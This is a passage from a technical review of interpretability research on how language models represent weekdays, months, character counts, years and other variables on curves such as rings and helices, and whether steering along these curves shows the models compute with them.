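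The model therefore represents the time of day at this token, but nearly all of it in a direction separate from the plane. The small part in the plane agrees with the finding of Engels and colleagues, since early hours shift the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The shift is at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the angle tracked time evenly and each anchor stood for midday, midnight would be about 26° from the anchor. The largest shift is a quarter of that, equivalent to about three hours.

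Phrases that don't suggest an earlier or later hour, such as "It was notably dusty on Monday", produced shifts of similar size. This control weakens the original finding more than the small angle does, because a small shift could still carry information about time if only time-related phrases produced it.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the position on the ring. They wrote prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and estimated the predicted hour from the probabilities the model gave to 625 ways of writing a time. They used 12 sentence openings with each of the seven days, leaving out openings for which the model already favoured one hour so strongly that steering might have no visible effect. They moved the activation at the day's token by up to half a step towards the next or previous day, at each layer from 2 to 28.

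If a full step along the ring were 24 hours, half a step would be 12 hours and the smallest amount tested, 0.15 of a step, would be 3.6 hours. The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size also had a negligible effect, less than 0.03 hours.

A negative result is only convincing if the method can detect an effect. To check that theirs could, the researchers took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed its component along the ring, and steered by the same distance in the remaining direction. The predicted hour moved 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the steering. So the model uses information about time at this token, and position on the ring carries almost none of it. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it doesn't depend on any theory about plateaus.

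### Undecided between two days

The points between anchors could instead represent indecision between days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that favour one day over another to varying degrees, covering every pair of days in both orders. The prompts range from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday", through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse. They read the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

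As the prompt became more balanced, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring, not around it. At an even split, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than for fully committed prompts. For example, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius for days two apart. The angle hardly changed. Activations were on average 0.22 of a day from the nearest spoke, compared with 0.19 before. When a prompt came to favour the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outwards again.

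Plotting only averages would have hidden this split. Suppose half the activations for "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday" lie on Monday's spoke, 0.43 from the center, and half lie on Wednesday's spoke at the same distance. Their average is 0.27 from the center, exactly in Tuesday's direction, although no activation is there. The researchers avoided this error by averaging the two groups separately.

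Five other wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the spokes are too close for the two groups to separate cleanly. This limits the test, because the spline fills the gaps between neighbouring days. Few people would expect the activation to follow the curve for days further apart, since uncertainty between Monday and Thursday doesn't imply Tuesday.

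The full stop may also be a poor place to measure the ring. In ordinary web text, the ring is clearest at the day's token and shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens. The committed prompts reached about half the full radius, so the signal was still present but weaker than at the day name.

### Weekdays in web text

The third test doesn't require guessing what the gaps might represent. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring at layer 28 and examined the other 32,799.

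Natural text seems at first to fill the gaps between days. Activations for the same day scatter around their average by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are 0.90 of the radius apart. If the scatter is bell-shaped and equal in all directions, about a third of the activations lie more than halfway towards a neighbouring day.

But most of the scatter may come from the preceding words, which could shift the activation by the same amount whichever day follows. To test this, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, averaged the seven resulting activations, and subtracted this average from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven clusters. By the same rough calculation, fewer than 1% of them would then lie past halfway.

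Subtracting the average would not remove the effect the researchers were looking for. If a phrase such as "late on" moved every day towards the next, the seven shifts would point in different directions around the ring and nearly cancel in the average. Subtracting that average would leave them almost unchanged, and the clusters would appear rotated. The researchers found that context mostly moves or rescales the whole ring without turning it.

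A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Tuesday" can't reflect the words after it. This limits what the excerpts can show, because English often puts the time after the day, as in "Tuesday night". Phrases like "late on Tuesday" could affect the activation, but the analysis doesn't examine them separately.

None of the three searches for natural activations covers the position that Wurgaft and colleagues steer, the last token of a question whose answer is a day. A model unsure of its answer might produce activations between the anchors there. The searches are strong evidence against reading points between the anchors as intermediate values at the day's own token, where Engels and colleagues first saw the shifts.

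### Temperature, colour and age

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete, since the concept has only seven values. They leave variables such as colour to future work.

A list of random numbers can have a mean of 350, and Sarfati and colleagues found that the probes for means of 300 and 400 largely predict the probe for 350. The car in the valley can also be at positions between the anchors, and steering along its curve produced frames that show it there.

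Bhalla and colleagues steered between anchors for several everyday variables in Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature they took 150 sentences of the form "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". Like the other variables, they sorted these by value into five to ten bins of equal width and averaged the activations in each bin at the last token of layer 19, after reducing them with PCA. They moved the activation in a straight line from each average to the next in five to ten small steps. At each step they recorded the probabilities of words that describe the variable:

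| Variable | What the prompt asks for | Words tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | a description, after "which is" | seven, from "freezing" to "burning" |
| Age | a description, after "They are" | young, middle, old, elderly |
| Colour | the name of a colour given as a hex code | seven, from "red" to "purple" |
| Year | the year, after a date | the numbers 17 to 21 |
| Weekday | the day | the seven days |

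A hex code is a six-character label that web designers use for a colour, so this task requires the model to map a nearly continuous range of colours to a few names. Bhalla and colleagues report that the outputs changed smoothly and predictably. For temperature, probability should then shift from "cold" through "chilly" and "nice" to "warm" as the activation moves between averages.

The path in these results consists of straight segments between neighbouring averages, and it was enough to produce smooth changes. Smooth output is therefore no reason to prefer a spline through the anchors over a chain of short lines. The comparison of curved and straight steering did not include such a chain as a baseline.

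The experiment is at most suggestive evidence that points between the anchors stand for intermediate values. Each bin contains many temperatures, so the points between two averages correspond to real temperatures, such as 65 degrees, that a sentence in the prompt could also state. Bhalla and colleagues don't describe comparing the model's answer under steering with its answer to such a sentence. Seven words are also a coarse measure for 150 temperatures. A model that stored only "cold", "mild" and "hot" could still produce gradual changes if its last layers blended them.

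The same procedure gave a smooth change from Wednesday to Thursday, even though steering the day's token at layer 2 produces a stepwise change. A smooth change at layer 19 therefore can't show that temperature is continuous in a way that weekdays are not. Comparing the two variables requires the same test at the same layer, with the output measured finely enough to reveal a step.

Images allow a more direct test of whether inputs fill the gaps, because a picture can show a shade halfway between two named colours. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* uses the eleven images that change from yellow to red, as well as sequences in which a line grows into a rectangle and then a square, and a standing figure tilts until it is lying down. The models studied convert each image into vectors and pass these to a language model. The researchers plotted the vectors along directions that push the language model towards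 particular answers, such as "yellow", "orange" and "red". When they used only the directions for the first and last concepts, each sequence followed a straight line.

It isn't very surprising that the vectors are consistent with continuity, because the network that converts images into vectors is a continuous function of the pixels. A small enough change in the picture always produces a small change in the vectors, even if the network sorts pictures into categories with steep boundaries. The eleven images can still show whether the vectors bunch near the named colours, which the paper judges from plots. The experiment also shows where the vectors for in-between colours lie, but the researchers didn't place an activation at one of those points to see whether the language model treats it as an in-between colour.

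## Does the model compute with the curve?

A model could answer weekday questions by turning the ring in whole steps, even if the points between Monday and Tuesday stand for nothing. But the model may also compute its answers without using the ring, even when steering along the ring changes them. Similarly, the hands of a quartz watch move in a circle, and pushing them forward changes the time people read. But the hands only display the time, which a chip keeps by counting the vibrations of a crystal.

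To show that a model computes with a curve, researchers have to find the parts of the network that read the curve and show that the result depends on its shape. They have come closest with the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For calendar questions, the evidence mostly suggests that models don't compute with the curve.

### Counting characters

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually predicts the breaks correctly by the third line. The width isn't given in the text, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines, count the characters on the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

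In their main example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line.

Attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, build up the character count in the first two layers as the network reads the line. Each counting head makes a rough estimate based on the number of tokens since the last line break and an average of about four characters per token, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a single direction, and the outputs form the curve only when added together. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

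The researchers first noticed the counts through dictionary features, which are vectors from a learned dictionary like that of a sparse autoencoder. Ten of them respond to position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. At most counts, two features are active, so a count of 50, for example, appears as a mixture of these two vectors. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone have averages close to the 150 anchors, with slight kinks near the feature vectors. Mixtures of neighbouring features can therefore cover all the counts in between. This isn't a held-out test, though, because the feature strengths come from the same activations being rebuilt.

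Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among the anchors. When the researchers set these dimensions to zero at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere. This shows that later layers depend on something in those dimensions, but they might do so even if the anchors did not form a curve.

A more specific test changed the count in the "aluminum" example. The researchers replaced each activation a with

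a − c(42) + c(n)

where c(n) is the anchor for a count of n. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, and adjusted the count at the preceding token to match. If the model compares the remaining space with the next word, a count of 40 or less should make room for "aluminum". Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. However, this was a single prompt, and the inserted values were anchors for whole counts, so the test says nothing about points between them.

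### Lining up two curves

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count with the line width, which it stores at the earlier line breaks. The widths lie along their own curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the two curves, which is the best evidence that a model uses a curve's shape.

An attention head computes a query from the current activation x and a key from each earlier activation y. The larger the inner product of the two, the more the head copies from that earlier token:

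score = (W_Q·x) · (W_K·y)

Suppose that a count i lies on a circle at the angle ωi, and a width k lies at the angle ωk. If the head's matrices turn the count forward by ωε before comparing the two, the score is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This is largest when ε characters remain (k − i = ε). The same rotation works for every width, so the head doesn't need separate rules for 50-character and 100-character lines.

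A straight line would not allow this, because if each activation held the count as one number, the score would be proportional to i·k. At a count of 42, the score would be twice as high for a width of 100 as for a width of 50, although the longer line has 58 characters left and the shorter one only 8.

Extra dimensions make the comparison sharper. With a single circle with a period of 300 characters, a line that is 40 characters away from the target distance still gets 67% of the maximum score. Adding circles with periods of 150 and 100 characters, for six dimensions in total, reduces the score to slightly below zero.

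The real curves are less regular, so the researchers checked the alignment in the model's weights. They had trained one probe for each count and one for each line width. They passed the count probes through a head's query matrix and the width probes through its key matrix, then compared the results. In the heads that detect the line end, each count aligned best with a width slightly larger than itself. A random head from the same layer did not show this pattern. The ringing in the counts creates weaker matches further away, but the softmax that turns scores into attention largely suppresses them.

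One such head can't reliably distinguish how many characters remain, since the first one examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Two others have different offsets and respond most strongly over other ranges. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but together the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, which account for 92% of the variance in the representation of the characters remaining. Removing these two dimensions again hurt mainly the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the average representation for the true number of characters remaining with the average for another number changed whether the model broke the line at "aluminum".

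To make the final decision, the model has to compare the number of characters remaining, r, with the length of the next word, w. About 90% of the way through the layers, the averages for r and w vary in nearly perpendicular directions. This keeps "8 left, 10 needed" apart from "10 left, 8 needed", which would be at the same point if both quantities moved the activation equally far in one direction. With separate directions, a flat boundary at r = w divides the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

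Gurnee and colleagues placed such a boundary using the averages and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random position where the line should break scored higher than a random one where it shouldn't. Some of the errors arise because the researchers used the length of the true next word, while the model has to guess that word. The boundary shows that the decision is easy to read from these activations, but the evidence that the model uses the counts comes from the interventions on them.

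### Line breaks in other models

The open models that T-Tech tested varied widely in how well they predicted line breaks. The GPT-2 models got 12% to 20% of the breaks right, compared with 71% to 78% for the Gemma-2 models. Pythia-410m reached 64% while the larger GPT-2-XL reached 20%, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more.

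GPT-2 also has the least orderly count curve. But among the better models, a clear count doesn't guarantee correct line breaks. A linear probe reads the count about equally well from Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, with an R² of 0.74 and 0.72 respectively, yet Pythia-160m gets only 36% of the breaks right. It may fail at another step, comparing the count with the width. T-Tech did not intervene on any model, so these results show where one can read the count, but not whether the model uses it.

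Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. At layer 5, the model's average activations for different character counts lie along a helix, and three principal components explain 96.8% of their variance. Removing these components greatly increased the distance between the predicted line break and the correct width, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

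They then tested whether a better helix would produce better line breaks. They trained one set of small additional weights to predict line breaks, and a second set only to move the activations towards an ideal helix, with no feedback on the output.

| Model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
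| Trained on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Original, with helix coordinates copied from either trained model | – | 12.9 |

Training on the helix alone cut the error nearly in half. But copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model had almost no effect, so most of the improvement must depend on other changes from the training. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activation, or copying from later layers, recovered much of the gain. The model trained on line breaks made the smallest errors, although its helix had hardly changed. The helix is therefore necessary for good line breaks in this model, but its precision doesn't seem to limit them.

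A related mechanism appears in the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct when it writes a sentence of a given length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads in one layer that respond at different distances from the end of the sentence. The same heads are active near the end of DNA sequences, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles. Their keys contain the target length and their queries contain the current position. Both lie on curves, and in two of the heads the query for a position aligns best with the key for the equal length.

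To test whether the stored length matters, Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at their closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. But they swapped whole activations, so the experiment shows only where the model stores the length. The evidence that the curves align comes only from observation.

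### When the curve becomes useful

If a model depends on a count curve, removing the subspace for the count should do more harm after the curve has formed than before. Chaudhari tested this in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* by training a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The curve emerged fairly abruptly during training, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the subspace had no effect early in training, but as the curve formed, removing it increasingly damaged the predictions and made line breaks less likely.

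This timing makes it less likely that the damage comes from an unrelated use of the same dimensions. But because the curve's shape and the information it carries emerge together, the timing can't distinguish their effects. The experiment also used only one line width, so the model didn't have to compare a count with a changing width. The results are therefore evidence about counting but not about the alignment of two curves.

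### Adding by rotation

A model could add two numbers on a helix by rotating the position of one by the angle of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name they take from earlier research on small networks. On a circle with period 10, 7 lies at 252° and 8 at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5, and 5 is the last digit of 15. On a circle with period 100, the angles are 25.2° and 28.8°, and their sum of 54° is the position of 15 itself.

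A weighted sum of the two positions can't perform this rotation, because the cosine of the combined angle contains products:

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

So the attention heads can bring the two numbers together, but a nonlinear step has to combine them. In a transformer, that step would normally happen in an MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last token, where MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then convert this helix into scores for the answer.

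They fitted the activations at the last token with helices for a, b and a + b and tested how well these fits could replace the real activations. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b was a better replacement than 27 principal components. They found the helix for the sum in all three models they studied and took this as compelling evidence that the models use the Clock algorithm.

The test shows that later layers can use a helix for the sum, but not how the model computed that sum. If a network represents numbers on helices, any method of addition could produce a sum on a helix, including looking up each pair in a table. To distinguish rotation from table lookup, we need to examine the MLPs that combine the numbers.

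Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the neurons there, that account for much of the addition. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 5, for example, responds again each time the sum increases by 5. Each neuron adds a vector to the activation, and the vectors from one group add up to a point at the correct angle for the sum.

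Each neuron reads two quantities from the activation, called the gate and the up projection, applies a nonlinear function to the gate, and multiplies the result by the up projection. In questions about the hour of the day, 17 of the 28 neurons have one quantity that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. For one neuron with period 5, the first of these is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

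These results support part of the Clock account, since the sum appears as angles on circles and the neurons multiply information from both numbers. But no single part of the network rotates a circle. Each neuron responds to particular combinations of numbers, and the correct angle appears only when their contributions are added.

### Replacing the starting day

If periodic representations help with ordinary addition, models plausibly use the weekday ring to answer weekday questions. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained a probe to find the ring in the top five principal components of the activations at the starting day's token, then moved the activation to another day's position on the ring. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

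So later layers read the starting day from the ring's plane. But the intervention replaces one day with another, which would work with seven points in any arrangement as long as the model could tell them apart. The model might rotate the ring to get the answer, or it might read "Friday" from the ring and compute the answer using a different representation.

### Months as numbers

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and traced the starting month, the number to add and the answer through the layers. For each, they searched for a small subspace that contained it. For example, copying the activations in the starting month's subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

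Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could replace either the starting month or the number to add without changing the other, with success rates of 93% and 97%. For weekdays, both rates were about 99%. After this MLP, they could no longer change the starting month cleanly but could replace the answer. The result was similar for hours of the day. For plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate before the MLP, but the answer appeared at the same point.

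If the MLP computes an ordinary sum, its result should work in other tasks. The researchers copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, where 14 should produce "February" because it is two more than 12. At layer 18, these transfers gave the expected answer about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without intervention. The researchers also copied sums from month questions into an addition prompt. With the sum from "six months after August", the model answered 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of these reverse transfers gave the expected sum, with or without an extra hundred, and none made the model answer with a month.

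The transfers also distinguish sums of 9 and 21, which both correspond to September and would be the same point on a ring with twelve positions. The representation at layer 18 must therefore contain more than a position on the month ring.

A subspace found by searching may change the model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace to produce it. Todd and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing part of an activation produced such illusory effects. The transfers between tasks reduce this concern, because Feucht and colleagues found the subspaces separately for each task and never trained them to transfer.

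They also trained probes on plain addition and used them to steer the calendar questions towards chosen sums. This worked on average, though not for every question. However, it required making the circles ten times larger than in the original activations, and such a strong intervention is weaker evidence of how the model normally computes the answer.

Removing neurons is a more direct test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with numbers to add limited to one week, year or day in the calendar tasks:

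| Task | No change | Without the 28 neurons | With only these neurons in the layer 18 MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

Llama's mistakes also fit ordinary addition better than rotation. When the question adds at most 24 months, Llama is always correct if the sum stays within the year, but only 55% of the time if it runs past December. On a ring, the step from December to January is like any other. Questions that cross the year also tend to have larger numbers, which could account for part of the gap.

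For weekdays, the evidence that the model converts days to numbers is less consistent. Sums copied from weekday questions into addition prompts came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Accuracy on weekday questions still drops without the 28 neurons, which shows that these questions depend on the same part of the network as addition.

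Todd and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found further support when they trained Llama on month questions with sums up to 24 and tested it on sums up to 96. Training only on the answers raised Llama's accuracy from 36% to 72%. At layer 18, the circles with periods based on ten became clearer. Their R² rose by 0.23 on average, compared with only about 0.04 for other periods. If the model had learned to rotate the ring of months, one would expect the circle with period 12 to improve instead.

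As with the line breaks, though, copying the clearer circles for the starting month and the number to add into the original model raised its accuracy only slightly, to 37%. The main obstacle may come after the addition. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into addition prompts, 63% of the transfers produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the result into the right month.

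### A ring that comes after the sum

The order of events at the last token explains how the answers can lie on a ring that the model didn't use for the addition:

| Layer in Llama 3.1 8B | What happens at the last token |
|---|---|
| 15 | The number to add arrives |
| 18, attention | The starting day or month arrives |
| 18, MLP | The model combines the two into a sum |
| 22–25 | Probes begin to find the ring of answers reliably |
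| 28 | Wurgaft and colleagues steer along the ring |

Probes detect a ring at the starting day's token throughout the network, but at the last token they don't detect one reliably until several layers after the sum. The model therefore appears to go from one ring to another through a representation in which neither calendar ring is prominent. However, the probes may have missed a ring, especially as they searched only the five leading principal components.

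The ring at the last token probably reflects the answers the model is about to give. Neighbouring months occur in similar contexts, so such a ring can form however the model selected the month. Steering at layer 28 acts on this later ring, so it moves the answer through the months in calendar order without repeating or reversing the addition at layer 18.

The ring could still help the model convert the sum into a month. The model has to turn 14 into February somewhere after layer 18, and the ring of answers becomes clear at about the same stage. Feucht and colleagues did not study how this conversion works. The network might wrap the sum around a circle with twelve positions, or it might learn separately which month belongs to each number. Its accuracy falls from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36, which would be surprising if it had a general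 method for wrapping sums around the circle.

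## Can the curve be found without labels or a known order?

To fit a spline, the analyst has to name the variable, label every input with its value, put the anchors in order and decide whether the curve closes. For weekdays, the calendar provides all of this information. But the method can't find a variable that nobody has thought of, and it is awkward to use for one whose shape is unclear, such as a schedule that only partly repeats. A spline also doesn't define a path for an activation that lies off it.

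Several methods from 2026 learn from the model some of what labels or a known order would provide. None has yet started with unlabelled activations and produced a curve whose intermediate points researchers have tested.

### Output distances instead of an order

Oozeer and colleagues replace the spline with a shortest path, which requires a way to measure distance in activation space. Ordinary distance weights all 4,096 directions equally, although many of them hardly affect the output. The researchers want two activations to count as close if they lead to similar answers.

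They train an encoder φ, a small network that turns an activation h into a code of 7 numbers for weekdays, 12 for months, 22 for letters and 91 for ages. For each pair of training questions, they compute the Hellinger distance dᵢⱼ between the model's two output distributions. The main part of the training then reduces

(|φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)| − dᵢⱼ)²

so that distances between codes match distances between outputs. The trained encoder gives a small step δ from the activation h the length

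√(δᵀG(h)δ), with G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

G is called a metric. J(h) is the encoder's Jacobian, so the first term makes steps that change the code long. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant ε gives some length to every step, including those that don't affect the code and would otherwise have zero length.

To steer from Monday to Thursday, a program starts with the straight line between the two anchors, divides it into 50 steps, and moves the 49 intermediate points to shorten the path. Nobody has to supply the order of the days or say whether they form a loop.

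The method still needs a list of answer tokens, such as the seven day names. For these questions, the list nearly provides the labels too, because an analyst could label each question with the day to which the model assigns the highest probability. The method also needs labelled questions to compute the two anchors that the path runs between. So in practice, it mainly saves the analyst from specifying the order.

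By the naturalness score, where lower is better, the shortest path did 12 times better than the straight line and the spline for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months. It did worse for letters and ages:

| Variable | Score, shortest path | Score, better baseline | In-between values visited, shortest path | In-between values visited, spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.009 | 0.101 | 63% | 37% |
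| Months | 0.046 | 0.112 | 50% | 82% |
| Letters | 0.035 | 0.023 | 28% | 59% |
| Ages | 0.531 | 0.188 | 14% | 95% |

Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines stayed natural for letters and ages because they hardly moved the output. The choice of distance is another possible explanation. The shortest route between two output distributions blends them directly. Halfway between a confident "20" and a confident "80", the model would split its probability between those two ages and put none on 50. A path that is short when measured by outputs therefore need not pass through the values in between, and for ages it visited only 14% of them.

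The better scores for weekdays and months may not come from the metric. The researchers point out that their method replaces all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while their baselines replace only 64 components. At the end of its path, their method replaces the activation with the target's complete anchor. A straight line in all 4,096 dimensions would end at the same activation, so the route can't explain why the target has a higher probability there (20% against 5% for weekdays, and 78% against 14% for ages).

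They also trained 15 encoders on the 64 weekday components, seven of them with output distances. All 15 scored almost exactly the same as the straight line. These encoders also had shorter codes, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the amount replaced matters more than the learned distance. Seven of the others learned only from which activations are near neighbours. In plots of codes learned this way, the weekdays lay around a loop. Seven points nearly always form some kind of loop, though, so testing their order would be more informative.

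For weekdays, the researchers also computed the exact metric by differentiating through the last few layers of the model instead of through the encoder. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, and the researchers conclude that the encoder is a sound substitute. But both searches start from the straight line, so their results would also agree this closely if neither had moved far from it. The paper leaves the missing control, a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions, to future work.

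### How a dictionary divides a curve

An analyst using a learned metric still has to choose the variable. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from ordinary text without a variable specified in advance, and Engels and colleagues found the calendar rings by clustering dictionary vectors. Bhalla and colleagues worked out how such a dictionary can represent a curve.

In the tidiest case, a small group of vectors spans the subspace that contains the curve. The same vectors are active for every value, and only their strengths change. These strengths can't be negative, so two perpendicular vectors cover only a quarter of a plane and can't rebuild a ring around the origin. But the days in a ring usually also share a component. If that component is at least 1.4 times as long as the ring's radius, three perpendicular vectors spaced evenly around it can rebuild every day.

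Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal decoder will use such a group if the dictionary contains one, reconstruction is accurate, and no two dictionary vectors are too similar. For a subspace of k dimensions, the cosine similarity between any two vectors must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.2 for three dimensions and 0.09 for the six dimensions of Claude's character counts. A dictionary with clusters of similar vectors, like those in which Engels and colleagues found the rings, is unlikely to meet this condition.

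The vectors can also tile the curve, each covering one stretch, as the ten features for character counts do. The paper calls the extreme case shattering: almost no two vectors are active together, and the curve breaks into separate pieces. In another case, called dilution, many overlapping vectors are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

Whether the autoencoder captures a curve depends on how many vectors it can use at once. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial activations in 128 dimensions, each a sum of points from a few of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. A dictionary of 512 vectors captured the shapes best with about four vectors active at a time. It broke the shapes into pieces when fewer were active and diluted them when there were more.

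Autoencoders of five designs, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and using 64 to 256 vectors at a time, diluted the curves, needing far more vectors to rebuild a curve than it has dimensions. For calendar years, many vectors responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A vector that is active for 1953, 1963 and 1973 doesn't mark a single stretch of the curve, so "tiling" describes the years only loosely.

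This makes a single dictionary vector unsuitable for interpolation. Strengthening it moves the activation in a straight line, which follows the curve for a short distance at most. To go further, the analyst has to weaken some vectors while strengthening others, and needs to know which ones belong together.

### Putting the pieces together

Similar directions are a poor guide to which vectors belong together, because vectors for distant stretches of a curve may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead examine which vectors are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to 1 if vector i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

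p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often vector i is active overall. The link Jᵢⱼ is positive if vectors i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Vectors that jointly span a curve should have positive links, and vectors that shatter it should have negative ones, so a strong link of either sign suggests that two vectors belong to the same curve.

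The model separates direct links from indirect ones. Suppose vectors A and B each have a link of 1 to vector C but none to each other, and every h is zero. A and B are correlated at 0.58 because both are linked to C, but the model still assigns zero to the link between them.

The researchers compared grouping methods on nine vectors, the best three for each of colours, days and temperature. The Ising links separated the three groups clearly, but similarity of direction and plain correlation did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one vector is active when another is, also separated them clearly, so this test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model.

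When the researchers applied the procedure to a whole dictionary, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which follows how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They describe the approach as a workaround, because vectors that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

A group of vectors defines a subspace, but someone still has to work out what varies in it and in what order. The order may be easier to find. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley recovered the calendar order of GPT-2's cluster of years almost perfectly from links between near neighbours. Clustering the vectors and then ordering the activations this way comes closest to finding a curve without labels or a known order, although a person had to recognise that the cluster was about years and choose where to start.

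### Labels without anchors

When every input has a label but few inputs share the same value, anchors are noisy and binning blurs the values together. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) presents the Manifold Probe, which fits a curve without anchors or bins.

An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year z, from the activation x. The Manifold Probe also chooses the target. It searches for a function f and weights w that make

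f(z) ≈ w·x + b

as accurate as possible for individual activations. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise a constant would win, and a penalty on bending keeps it smooth. The probe then searches for another function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, a regression finds the direction uₖ in which the activation moves as fₖ changes. The curve is

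φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d·f_d(z)

With enough functions and data, this formula reproduces the average activation for each value, apart from a constant shift, as anchors would. With only a few functions, it keeps the parts of the curve that can be estimated most reliably from a single activation, whereas PCA on anchors keeps the parts where the averages differ most.

The method assumes that everything else about the inputs is independent of the value. If the older works in a dataset were mostly books and the newer ones mostly songs, the curve fitted for years would partly reflect the difference between books and songs.

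Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, half of them held out for testing. The function that new activations predicted best was nearly the year itself. The activations also predicted further functions, and after a rotation the leading five roughly separated the decades, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44. The year curve therefore contains information beyond a single straight axis, but one title indicates its decade only roughly. A similar fit for 17,381 places in the United States distinguished many of the states.

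To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title and recorded which release year the model predicted. Release years within two years of the target became more probable. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14 and disappeared from layer 20 onwards. The method's own formula implies a factor of 1 instead of 100, so the steered activations may be unlike any that a title produces. Modell compared the results with unsteered runs but not with steering along a straight year direction, so they don't show that steering along the curve works better.

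### A direction that changes along the way

When values have names but no numbers, their order may still be enough to fit a curve. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) study visual qualities in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They describe each quality with five phrases in order, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generate an image from each phrase, starting from the same random noise so that the images differ mainly in the hair. The activations for the middle three phrases lay well away from the straight line between those for the outer two.

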